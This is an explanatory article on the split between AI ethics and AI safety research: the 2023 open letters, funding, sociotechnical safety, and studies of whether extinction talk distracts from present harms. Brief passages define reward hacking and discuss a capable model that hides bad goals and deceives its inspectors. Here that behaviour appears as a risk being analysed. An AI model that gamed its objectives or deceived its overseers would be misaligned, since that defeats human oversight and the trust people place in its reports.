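# Sociotechnical AI safety and the call to move money away from existential-risk research

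## AI ethics and AI safety as two research communities

AI ethics and AI safety are two fields that study the harm artificial intelligence can do. AI ethics deals with the harms and injustices of systems already in use, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers who label training data. AI safety aims to prevent accidents, misuse and loss of control, and much of it concerns systems more capable than today's. Some safety researchers work on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In 2023, members of the two fields quarrelled publicly over which harms should come first. Some AI ethics scholars also argue that money spent on preventing AI-caused extinction should go to the people AI already harms.

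### Questions, methods and venues

AI ethics and AI safety both took shape in the mid-2010s, as organisations began to put AI to practical use, according to *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026). AI safety started from alignment, the technical work of making an AI system pursue the goals its designers or users intend. Its founding worry came from the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive tasks, could escape human control. A 2016 paper, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, turned that worry into a list of engineering problems, according to *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025). One is reward hacking, where a system earns a high score by exploiting a flaw in how its designers measure success.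 Another is scalable oversight, the supervision of systems whose work people can no longer check directly. In a typical safety paper, researchers train a model, attack it or analyse its internal workings, and report measurements.

AI ethics developed from older studies of technology and society, and grew faster once deployed systems began to cause documented harm. Its researchers audit systems for bias, interview the people affected, and look for legal or institutional ways to hold someone responsible. They publish mainly at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which began in 2018, and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society. Safety researchers publish at the large machine-learning conferences and argue on web forums such as LessWrong and the Alignment Forum. According to Roytburg and Miller, the two communities share the term "alignment" but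 understand it differently, with safety researchers treating it as a problem of control and ethics researchers treating it as a problem of justice, asking whose goals the system serves.

AI ethics and AI safety researchers seldom write together. Roytburg and Miller examined 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025, and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. About 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields. However, Roytburg and Miller sorted the papers by keyword, and 51% of authors with two or more papers had used keywords from both fields, so the gap may be narrower than the 83.1% figure suggests.

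Researchers disagree about where the border between AI ethics and AI safety should run. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) propose that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI belongs to AI safety. They write that many safety researchers would probably agree if asked, but in practice often treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal and keep the label for catastrophic risks from future systems. The label affects whose work people read, who wins grants and whom governments consult as experts.

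### The sociotechnical view

Ethics researchers often describe their approach as sociotechnical, meaning that they study a technology together with the people, institutions, incentives and power relations around it. Policing is one example. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna, writing in Scientific American, list wrongful arrests among the dangers of AI tools already on the market.

Suppose a police force buys a face-matching program that passes its tests, wrongly matching two strangers only once in 100,000 comparisons and doing equally well for every ethnic group. Detectives then compare a still from a shop camera with a million driving-licence photographs. On average the program will return about ten innocent people, whether or not the thief is in the database. Little harm follows if the detectives treat each match as a lead and check alibis, but if the force lets them arrest on a match alone,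 innocent people will go to jail. A more accurate program would only reduce the number. The remedy is largely accountability, meaning arrangements that make those who build or use AI answer for its effects. Here that means a rule against arrests on a match alone, disclosure to the defence, and liability for mistakes.

Researchers disagree about the worth of this kind of evidence, which comes from studying people. Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 researchers across both fields and interviewed 17. Those with a technical background tended to value research on human subjects less and to collaborate less across disciplines. Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through a conference meant to bring the fields together, so the divide could well be wider among researchers who don't attend.

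### Who pays

Much of the philanthropic money for AI safety comes from a few donors, several of them connected to effective altruism, a movement that seeks to do the most good per unit of money or effort. The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest on the movement's online forum, lists Coefficient Giving (until recently Open Philanthropy) as by far the largest, with about $400 million in 2025 and an expected $1 billion in 2026. Longview Philanthropy follows with $60 million in 2025 and the Survival and Flourishing Fund with $35 million. Many of these figures are best guesses from public information. Some laboratories draw on several of the same donors. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among that safety lab's principal supporters.

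Ethics research relies more on general-purpose foundations and public research councils. In 2025 ten American foundations, including Ford, Mozilla and MacArthur, announced a five-year, $500 million programme (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI commits $500 million to build a people-centered future for AI*). That averages $100 million a year, but it also covers education, the arts, labour and security, so only part of it will pay for AI ethics as defined here. *Humanity AI's First $18M*, a blog post by the vendor Granted AI, reports an early grant of $3 million to Data & Society, a research institute that studies the social effects of technology. In Britain, *The Responsible AI Ecosystem* (Tollon and Vallor, 2025) records that the Arts and Humanities Research Council is putting £15.9 million into a responsible-AI programme that runs from 2022 to 2028.

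### The open letters of 2023

Two open letters brought the dispute into the newspapers. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, dated 22 March 2023, called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It has since gathered 31,810 signatures. The letter warned of propaganda and lost jobs as well as "loss of control of our civilization". Among other things, it asked for audits, new regulators and liability for harm, all familiar proposals in AI ethics.

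The first reference in the open letter calling for an AI pause was *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 FAccT paper on the harms of large language models. The paper's listed authors objected to the letter. They included Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), and Emily Bender, a linguistics professor at the University of Washington. The group agreed with some of the letter's recommendations, such as watermarks for synthetic media, but found them overshadowed by "fearmongering and AI hype", as quoted in Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they wrote that regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices.

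Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, responded in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that both short-term and long-term risks should be taken seriously. In the same report, Shiri Dori-Hacohen, whose research the letter cited, argued that current AI could already worsen existential threats without coming close to human-level intelligence. She said it could do so by influencing decisions about nuclear war or climate change, a view that fits neither camp neatly.

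Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who studies existential risk, raised the role of money. In Popular Science's *There's a glaring issue with the AI moratorium letter*, Torres said that enthusiasts had promoted AGI as humanity's saviour, that billionaires had believed them and companies had started building it, and that the same people were now alarmed by the speed of development. Gebru and Torres later developed this criticism into the TESCREAL thesis, named for seven ideologies that they say drive the pursuit of AGI.

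On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published the second letter, a single sentence ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The executives' signatures added to suspicion of the statement, which Dylan Baker, an engineer at DAIR, called "self-serving hype disguised as raising the alarm" in Popular Science's *Big Tech’s latest AI doomsday warning*. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, replied that it would be reckless either to ignore present harms or to prioritise them exclusively.

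In June the executive committee of FAccT issued its own statement, which more than 250 members of the community eventually signed. It urged policymakers to use the tools that research had already produced. The philosopher Seth Lazar sat on the committee. The signatories included Gebru and Alondra Nelson, a sociologist and former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, as well as people known for work on catastrophic risk, such as David Krueger, Andrew Critch and Roman Yampolskiy. According to VentureBeat's *Former White House advisors and tech researchers co-sign new statement*, Nelson wrote when she shared the statement online that present harms and uncertain future hazards both "warrant urgent attention".

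### Three demands

Critics of the safety field ask for several things, often in the same breath. Three demands need separating:

1. Widen the safety agenda, so that it covers institutions, power and present harms as well as the behaviour of models.
2. Give extinction less attention in the press, in politics and in regulation.
3. Move the money from existential-risk research to accountability and to affected communities, the groups who bear an AI system's effects, often without a say in its design.

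Widening the AI safety agenda does not by itself take anything away from extinction research. Lazar and Nelson's 2023 article in *Science* argues for a wider agenda, as does AI Now Institute's *AI Now joins civil society groups in statement calling for regulation*, which holds that safety is "more than a purely scientific endeavor" for the laboratory because AI systems operate inside institutions. Someone could accept both arguments and also want more spent on preventing extinction.

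The call to give existential risk less attention also assumes that talk of extinction distracts people from harms they could act on now, as *Nature* argued in a 2023 editorial. That might be true of newspapers but not of legislatures, or the reverse. The scarce resource is often regulators' time, which foundations can't reallocate through their grants. Data & Society's *AI Harms Are Already Here*, for instance, calls for enforceable government rules on present harms, starting from the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

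Those who want to move the money have the most to prove. They have to show that a dollar does more good in accountability work than in research on extinction risk, and that a dollar taken from the second would go to the first. A donor who stops funding alignment research may fund malaria nets instead, or keep the money.

### How often the fields engage with each other

The research literature appears to contain much less conflict between the two fields than the letters suggest. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, a study from March 2026, revised in October, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) assembled 3,555 papers published up to July 2025, 1,775 from ethics and 1,780 from safety. They used a language model to read each paper and score it on two four-point scales. Engagement measures how far a paper takes on the other field's positions, and integration measures how far it brings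 the other field's concerns into its own work. Each paper falls into one of four modes, depending on whether each score is low (below 3) or high. The table leaves out 19 papers whose full text was unavailable.

| Mode | Engagement | Integration | Papers | Share of ethics papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | Low | Low | 3,373 | 96.0% | 94.8% |
| Compartmentalized coexistence | Low | High | 72 | 1.36% | 2.71% |
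| Critical bridging | High | High | 59 | 1.19% | 2.14% |
| Radical confrontation | High | Low | 32 | 1.48% | 0.34% |

A coexisting paper presents the other field's concerns alongside its own without arguing about them. A bridging paper applies both fields to one problem, for example by using a safety technique for training models on human preferences to examine whose preferences a model should follow. A confrontational paper rejects the other field's framing. The study's examples of this type include Gebru and Torres's TESCREAL article.

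Disengagement was by far the most common category, at 95.4% of all papers. This need not mean hostility, since a paper on noisy sensor data has little reason to discuss welfare claimants, and most papers in any two neighbouring specialisms would probably engage little with each other too. The difference between the two fields is more informative. Ethics papers were over four times as likely as safety papers to be confrontational, although only 26 ethics papers were, while safety papers more often coexisted or bridged.

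The two fields' topics overlap more than their limited engagement with each other would suggest. Both study opaque models, unreliable benchmarks, weak governance, undisclosed training data and malicious use, though for different reasons. Ethics researchers study opacity because they want explanations that, for example, a person refused a loan could act on, while safety researchers want to see inside a model well enough to monitor and control it. Both fields also develop methods for eliciting human values and building them into systems. They meet most directly on alignment with human values. The safety category "reward modelling and learning" appears in 25% of bridging papers and 38% of confrontational ones, against 10% of disengaged papers. They hardly meet on technical robustness, which features in a fifth of disengaged papers and in none of the 91 that bridge or confront.

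The classification deserves some caution. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked 272 papers by hand: all 172 that the model had first placed in one of the three rare modes, plus 100 random disengaged ones. Their initial agreement with the model, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for integration. It rose to 0.68 and 0.62 after they read the model's reasons and changed their scores where persuaded, so the higher figures do not reflect independent judgments. They also checked only a small share of the disengaged papers. If the model missed real engagement in 1% of all disengaged papers, it would have misclassified about 34, more than the whole confrontational group.

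The sample also leaves out the places where much of the dispute happens. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) locates the 2023 dispute on Twitter, at conferences, in preprints and in public wagers between opposing researchers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that formal papers may miss discussion on social media and the safety forums. They set aside "sociotechnical AI safety", the approach Lazar and Nelson advocate, because they found it unclear what the term means in practice. Their study also doesn't cover funding, although they suspect it may be one of the main causes of confrontation.

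## Lazar and Nelson's case for a sociotechnical approach to safety

Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson argued for a wider safety agenda in *AI Safety on Whose Terms?*, which *Science* published in July 2023, six weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction. In *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science*, Lazar says they argue against a narrow technical approach and call for more work that places AI's risks within the larger systems AI is part of. According to Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* (2024), Lazar and Nelson hold that the prevailing technical agenda can't settle how to make AI companies accountable, and that safety work has to consider the values of many groups.

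Even if alignment researchers succeeded completely and models did exactly what their users intended, an insurer could use one to find lawful pretexts for refusing claims. Someone would still have to decide what the insurer may ask of its model and who compensates the claimants.

Neither Lazar nor Data & Society describes a call to end or defund alignment research. One line of the article, quoted by Chen and Metcalf in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, does sound exclusive: "Only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit current and potential dangers of advanced AI." But Chen and Metcalf treat sociotechnical analysis as a complement to technical analysis, and Lazar seems to as well. Lazar helped to organise a November 2023 meeting at Stanford, which Valenzuela and Harding (2024) report on in *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety*. In the opening remarks, Lazar said that the best hope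 lay in combining deep technical work with an equally robust understanding of incentives and power. The words "potential dangers" also suggest that Lazar and Nelson wanted the approach to cover future systems as well as present harms.

According to Chen and Metcalf, the term "sociotechnical" comes from British coal mining. After the Second World War, a mine owner brought in large machines that should have raised output per worker. The miners had worked in small, stable teams paid by the weight of coal they dug, and the machines broke up those teams. Discontent and slowdowns wiped out the gains. Researchers from the Tavistock Institute concluded that the owner had to treat the machinery and the miners' social life as a single "socio-technical system".

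### From a safe model to a safe system

Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019), in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, had already worked out much of the reasoning for research on fairness. Computer scientists usually treat a program as a box that turns inputs into outputs, and ignore the rest. Selbst and colleagues argue that fairness belongs to courts and workplaces, so a researcher who measures it inside the box is measuring the wrong thing. They describe five traps:

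- Framing: modelling only part of the system that has to be fair.
- Portability: moving a tool to a setting where its assumptions fail.
- Formalism: replacing a contested idea such as fairness with a formula.
- Ripple effect: overlooking how a new tool changes the institution that adopts it.
- Solutionism: assuming that the answer must be a piece of technology.

Their example of the framing trap is a program that scores how likely a defendant is to miss a court date. Judges see the score but don't always follow it. Suppose the program recommends jail before trial for 20% of defendants in each of two ethnic groups. If judges overrule half of those recommendations for one group and a quarter for the other, the court will jail 10% of the first group and 15% of the second, a disparity that an audit of the program alone would miss.

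*AI Development for the Public Interest* (2021) applies the idea of the framing trap to AI safety. It acknowledges that safety researchers already ask what happens when a system with a badly chosen objective enters the world, but argues that technical researchers sometimes still frame problems too narrowly.

The clearest evidence for the argument comes from accidents. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (Raji and Dobbe, 2024), written for a 2020 workshop, compares three problems from the 2016 list that shaped technical safety research with real failures. One is safe exploration, which means limiting the harm a system does while it is still learning. The paper compares this problem with Uber's tests of self-driving cars on public roads, where a human operator sat in each car to take over if necessary. On 18 March 2018, one of the cars killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona.

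Press reports focused on the software, which had failed to identify a pedestrian crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator had been looking at a phone. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Uber already had the kind of backup a safety researcher might recommend for moments when the operator wasn't watching. Managers could review operators' behaviour after each trip, but "rarely did so". The board blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture".

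The crash shows that a safeguard can work as designed and still fail because nobody uses it. Better software could still have helped, since a car that recognised the woman in time could have braked. Raji and Dobbe also chose cases to fit the problems on the list, so their paper doesn't show how often organisations rather than models are to blame. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) makes the general point more strongly. It draws on the safety engineer Nancy Leveson to argue that individuals' bad decisions lead to accidents only when the structure of the system allows them to.

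Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, all at Google DeepMind, turned this thinking into a scheme for testing in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). They proposed three layers of evaluation. The first, capability, covers the model and its parts. To study misinformation, for instance, an evaluator measures how often the model produces false statements. The second, human interaction, covers what happens when people use the system, such as whether readers believe the falsehoods and whether a label changes their minds. The third, systemic impact, covers effects on society, the economy and the environment, such as whether trust in news declines, which depends partly on whether a country has institutions that check facts.

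Weidinger and colleagues then collected the safety evaluations they knew of up to October 2023. Most tested capability, and few tested the other two layers. Of 83 evaluations of how systems misrepresent or demean social groups, 60 covered only text. The team acknowledges that the collection is incomplete, and it is now three years old. The shortage may be due as much to difficulty as to neglect, since a capability test might take an afternoon, whereas a decline in public trust takes years and has many possible causes.

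### What an optimiser does to those it leaves out

A more surprising argument for Lazar and Nelson's position comes from a theorem in technical safety research. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about L features of the world and a robot whose instructions mention only J of them, where J is smaller than L. The person's utility rises with every feature. Resources are limited, so beyond some point the robot can raise one feature only by lowering another. The robot maximises a proxy, a score that depends only on the J features.

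If an omitted feature is above its minimum, the robot can score higher by shifting a little of the resource from that feature to one in the proxy. The process therefore settles, if it ever does, only when every omitted feature is at its minimum.

That need not be terrible if the floors are high enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the damage has no limit under two conditions. First, pushing the world far enough in any direction must make it either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for every utility level, the set of feasible states with at least that utility must be compact.) Second, at least one omitted feature must have a low enough floor. For any utility level, however low, some floor then guarantees that the robot will push utility below that level.

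The harm can take a while to appear. In the paper's example, a recommendation system optimises advertising revenue and engagement quality but ignores content diversity and community well-being. Total utility rises at first, levels off and then falls quickly.

According to Valenzuela and Harding, Hadfield-Menell suggested at the Stanford workshop that the features could stand for people. Each person or group cares about something different, and an optimiser that ignores one group will eventually make that group worse off than before, not just deny it the benefits.

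Suppose three groups share 9 units of a resource, and total welfare is ln a + ln b + ln c, where a, b and c are their shares. Equal shares of 3 give a total of about 3.30. An optimiser that counts only the first two groups will move resources away from the third. Once the third group has 0.01 units and the others split the rest, total welfare is about −1.6, and at 0.0001 units it is about −6.2. The combined welfare of the first two groups, however, has risen from about 2.20 to 3.01. If those two groups control the system, they have no self-interested reason to stop it, so the excluded group needs some power to make them listen.

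The result relies on an independence assumption. The simplest conditions Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give for it include additive separability, meaning that utility and resource use are each a sum of separate terms, one per feature. Workshop audience members objected that real systems may not satisfy the formal conditions, and that dropping independence might avoid the conclusion.

They have a point. If the third group grows the first group's food, so that the first group's welfare is ln a + ½ ln c, an optimiser working only for the first two groups would now leave the third 1.8 units, which is unfair but far from ruinous. Similarly, employers need workers, and video platforms need people who make videos. The theorem therefore applies best to groups that have little that the others want.

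Inclusion also doesn't follow directly from the mathematics. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose stopping the robot from changing the omitted features, or letting a human revise the proxy at regular intervals. An engineer could attempt either without consulting anyone, though someone would have to notice what the excluded people were losing. The theorem stops applying only if inclusion is complete. If designers include the third group but forget a fourth, the theorem applies to the fourth instead.

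### Two attempts at inclusion

Two AI developers have tried asking the public what rules their models should follow. *STELA* (Bergman, Marchal and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind study with 44 Americans from four groups: women, Latinos, African Americans and Southeast Asians. Experts listed kinds of abusive language aimed at each group, and the researchers used these to generate sample chatbot conversations, from which they chose ambiguous ones. Participants rated the samples and then discussed them in eight online focus groups. The researchers turned the discussions into a set of rules and compared it with three sets that developers had written. The community's rules differed from the developers' in important ways, according to Valenzuela and Harding, and participants said the process helped them feel empowered.

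Anthropic ran a larger experiment with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. The experiment used Constitutional AI, a method in which a language model ranks possible answers against a written list of principles and developers use the rankings for training. Anthropic's researchers had previously written the list themselves. For Collective Constitutional AI, a representative sample of about 1,000 Americans voted on principles and proposed new ones, and the organisers kept those with enough agreement. The resulting list differed significantly from Anthropic's. A model trained on the public list performed as well as one trained on Anthropic's list and showed slightly less social bias on a standard test.

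Valenzuela and Harding report that the workshop audience questioned whether a leading AI developer could make rules legitimate by running the consultation itself. The objection concerned STELA, in which the researchers also drafted the rules and, according to *CALMA* (2025), selected the conversations and themes. Much the same objection could be made to Collective Constitutional AI. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) credit Deep Ganguli, who presented the project for Anthropic at Stanford, with leading the training and evaluation of the models.

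This objection is more about authority than accuracy. The finding that the public's rules differ from the developers' holds regardless of who paid for the study, and outsiders can rarely train a large model themselves. But a company that consults the public only learns what people want and isn't obliged to act on it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the Collective Constitutional AI process as a kind of majority rule, and the workshop audience worried that a search for consensus would favour majority views. A principle that matters greatly to a small group could fail because most voters have no opinion on it. STELA's focus groups avoid this by seeking out minorities, but their 44 participants can't represent the four populations they came from.

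### Use in engineering

Some of the practical guidance for a sociotechnical approach comes from older safety engineering. At the Stanford workshop, Shalaleh Rismani presented System Theoretic Process Analysis, a method for finding hazards. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent, then map who or what controls each part of the system, identify the control actions that could be unsafe, and work out how each could lead to a loss. Analysts applying it to the Uber programme would probably have asked who checks the operators. As Valenzuela and Harding point out, the method depends on analysts already knowing which losses matter. It may also work less well for chatbots, because their inputs and outputs are so varied.

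Some disputes have no engineering answer. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2019) discusses a test of Amazon's face-recognition service, Rekognition, in which the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) compared arrest photographs with pictures of members of Congress. The service wrongly matched some members, 40% of whom were people of colour. Amazon replied that the ACLU had set the confidence threshold lower than the company recommended for that use. Even if engineers raise the threshold, they can't decide on their own whether the police should be free to lower it. A sociotechnical analysis can show who has to make that decision without prescribing what it should be.

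A more awkward problem is that the term "sociotechnical" is vague. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh left the approach out of their study of 3,555 papers for this reason. Their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), was milder, listing the idea as an open question that needs "further investigation". Chen and Metcalf, who favour the approach, concede that governments sometimes leave the word undefined, and that some technologists have arguably used it to dismiss social problems as somebody else's job.

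*AI Safety for Everyone* also gives some evidence against the charge that safety research is narrow. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, and found work on many practical risks. The most common risk was noisy or unusual data, and only some papers discussed extinction directly. However, the largest group of papers developed and tested algorithms, which fits Lazar and Nelson's complaint about a technical agenda. The review may understate sociotechnical work because it excluded papers about a single application that offered no general lessons. Studies of one hospital or police force would often be excluded for this reason.

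Projects from 2025 and 2026 make the idea more concrete. *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) presents Samiksha, a way of testing health chatbots in which community members supply data and work with specialists to decide what to test and how to judge the answers. *CALMA* sets out a process for discovering which values matter in a particular setting before aligning a model with them. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) draws on Weidinger and colleagues' three layers in discussing why people label the same text differently. On the policy side, Dobbe's *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the International AI Safety Report, an expert assessment for governments, from the standpoint of safety engineering.

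Most of these projects concern measurement and consultation. They give engineers specific tasks, but they do less to create the accountability that Lazar and Nelson asked for, because a company can run a careful test and ignore the result. Weidinger and colleagues themselves say that evaluation must have real consequences.

### When the model has bad goals

The hardest test for the approach is a capable model that pursues goals nobody intended. Better institutions might not help much if the model can hide what it is doing.

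Some safety researchers who take catastrophe seriously still think their field overrates technical work. In *Reframing AI Safety as a Neverending Institutional Challenge*, Casper argues that alignment is enough for safety only if no catastrophe arises from the combined effects of many systems, and if the people in control are reliably benevolent and responsible. Casper doubts both. Casper considers nuclear technology already "aligned", since power stations and bombs do what their users want, yet nuclear war remains a danger for institutional reasons. Better alignment could make matters worse by speeding up development and making misuse more effective. Casper would give priority to government capacity, transparency, accountability and preparation for disasters.

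A commenter on the post replied that technical alignment is necessary, even if not sufficient. The commenter compared it to high-security laboratories, which are worth inventing even though some virologists don't use them, and said one group can improve the laboratories while another campaigns for their use. Casper agreed that alignment solutions should exist, but thought researchers were more likely than not already good enough at alignment.

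Much depends on that last judgment, but Casper's support for it is thin. It rests mainly on the history of wars and engineering disasters, few of which happened while people were following the best safety practices of the time. Unlike a reactor, an AI model might try to deceive its inspectors. Uber's managers would have seen the phone if they had reviewed their operators, but a manager reviewing a deceptive model's output might see nothing wrong. Institutions could still require tests or delay or forbid a release, which matters a great deal if alignment proves difficult, but they would need technical methods for detecting bad goals to know when to act.

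David Krueger, one of the catastrophic-risk researchers who signed the FAccT statement, takes a similar view of institutions but expects alignment to be hard. In the talk *Sociotechnical AI safety*, Krueger argues that companies will spend too little on safety because a company gains from deploying a risky system while everyone else shares the risk of extinction. Partial progress on alignment can increase the danger by making a model useful enough to sell before anyone can trust it, when a worse-aligned model would have been useless and stayed in the laboratory. Keeping a human in charge will also become a serious disadvantage, because people take weeks over decisions that a machine could make in milliseconds.

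Even perfect alignment would not settle whom the model obeys. Krueger expects an extreme concentration of power if it obeys its developer, and perhaps something like anarchy if it obeys every user. Krueger tells safety researchers that the AI ethics community has relevant expertise that hardly anyone in AI safety understands. Krueger wants the wider agenda because of extinction risk, and would go well beyond audits and consultation, concluding in the talk that humanity may have to forgo AI to a significant extent for a long time.

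## The Nature editorial and whether extinction talk crowds out present harms

In late June 2023, about four weeks after the one-sentence statement on extinction, *Nature* ran an editorial headed "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The philosopher Huw Price (2024) quotes its main claims in *Big bang, low bar*. The editors compared warnings of extinction to "a magician's sleight of hand" that draws attention away from the real issues. They wrote that the image of AI as an all-powerful machine helps technology firms because "it encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry".

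According to *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), the editorial also claims that doomsday talk feeds a race between nations to develop AI, including AI weapons, and that it lets a small group of executives and technologists dominate the debate over regulation.

Most of these claims are about the effects of talking about extinction. They could be true even if the danger is real, since a firm, for example, can profit from an accurate warning.

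### Price's reply

Price objects mainly to the editors' dismissal of the risk. Price argues that the larger a possible loss is, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. According to the 2023 preprint *Big Bang, Low Bar*, Price was formerly academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, and Price and Matthew Connolly also answered the editorial in a letter to *Nature*.

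Price's main example is the space shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded after launch in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. Engineers at Thiokol, which supplied the seals in the booster rockets, had warned that freezing weather could make the seals fail. NASA officials objected to a delay, and Thiokol's managers overruled their own engineers. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure, but engineers surveyed by the physicist Richard Feynman put the chance at about 1 in 100.

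Price suggests holding AI to a safety standard at least as strict as that of commercial aviation, which has about one serious accident per 10 million flights. With eight billion people alive, a 1 in 10 million chance of extinction would still mean 800 expected deaths. Price concludes that anyone who wants to set the risk aside carries the heavier burden of proof, and that *Nature* couldn't have had the expertise to meet it.

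One objection is that such a rule would let anyone block anything by imagining a large enough disaster. Price replies that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny. Price accepts that they are matters of opinion, but people who have to decide often have nothing better than experts' rough estimates.

The rule supports taking extinction seriously, but it doesn't determine how a foundation should divide its budget. Suppose a foundation accepts that AI has a 1% chance of killing everyone. If another $100 million of research would lower that chance by one in a million, the grant would save 8,000 lives in expectation. If it would lower the chance by one in a billion, the grant would save eight. The danger is the same size in both cases, so the foundation also needs to know how much its next grant would achieve, both in extinction research and in accountability work. Price acknowledges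 that time and money are limited and recommends a single community that works on both kinds of risk, but this doesn't settle how to divide the money between them.

Some funders reason much as Price does. Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that a low probability of a very big outcome had justified the organisation's early attention to AI safety. But Berger also considers how much others already spend on a problem, and gives this as a reason for not spending more on American democracy. A funder who applies both tests could agree with Price about extinction and still stop funding work to prevent it once enough other donors were funding that work.

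### A fixed pool or a growing one

The editorial's complaint about distraction can mean that extinction talk makes people worry less about present harms, or that it diverts money from work on those harms. Either could happen without the other. For example, the public could stay worried about biased decisions while foundations moved their grants elsewhere.

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, explains why warnings of extinction could either hurt or help ethics research. If the two fields share a fixed pool of attention and money, any gain for one is a loss for the other. But the warnings might also convince people that AI's effects on society matter in general, which would enlarge the pool.

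Suppose ethics research gets 20% of a pool of $100 million. Warnings of extinction bring in new donors, who double the pool but prefer safety research, so the share for ethics falls to 15%. Ethics research now gets $30 million instead of $20 million. It would lose money only if its share fell below 10%.

Money can grow in this way more easily than some kinds of attention can. A parliamentary committee that becomes more interested in AI still sits for the same number of days, although it could give AI some of the time it spends on other subjects.

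Häggström, a mathematician who leans towards the safety side, says the question is empirical and unanswered. He expected to find researchers in AI safety and AI ethics telling each other to step back, but found that such calls came overwhelmingly from AI ethics.

### What readers worry about

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about worry in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first experiment had 3,000 American participants, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. In each, one group read five headlines with short introductions that presented AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines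 in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing consistent across groups.

Participants then rated AI's capability to cause various outcomes, the likelihood of those outcomes within ten years, and their impact if they happened, though not every experiment used all three measures. Extinction headlines raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how these headlines affected ratings of immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation. The p-value is the chance of seeing an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values because they tested many hypotheses.

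| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Scale | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

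Six of the seven effects are increases, though only one is clearly distinguishable from zero. The one decrease, in the perceived impact of immediate harms, is the largest effect in the table and narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance. It didn't recur in the third experiment. The unadjusted p-value there (0.45) implies a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so a drop of 0.42 looks unlikely. However, the third experiment had no British participants, and it asked people to rate every statement, whereas the second asked about only one of each kind.

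In the third experiment, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes says discussion of long-term risks doesn't "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

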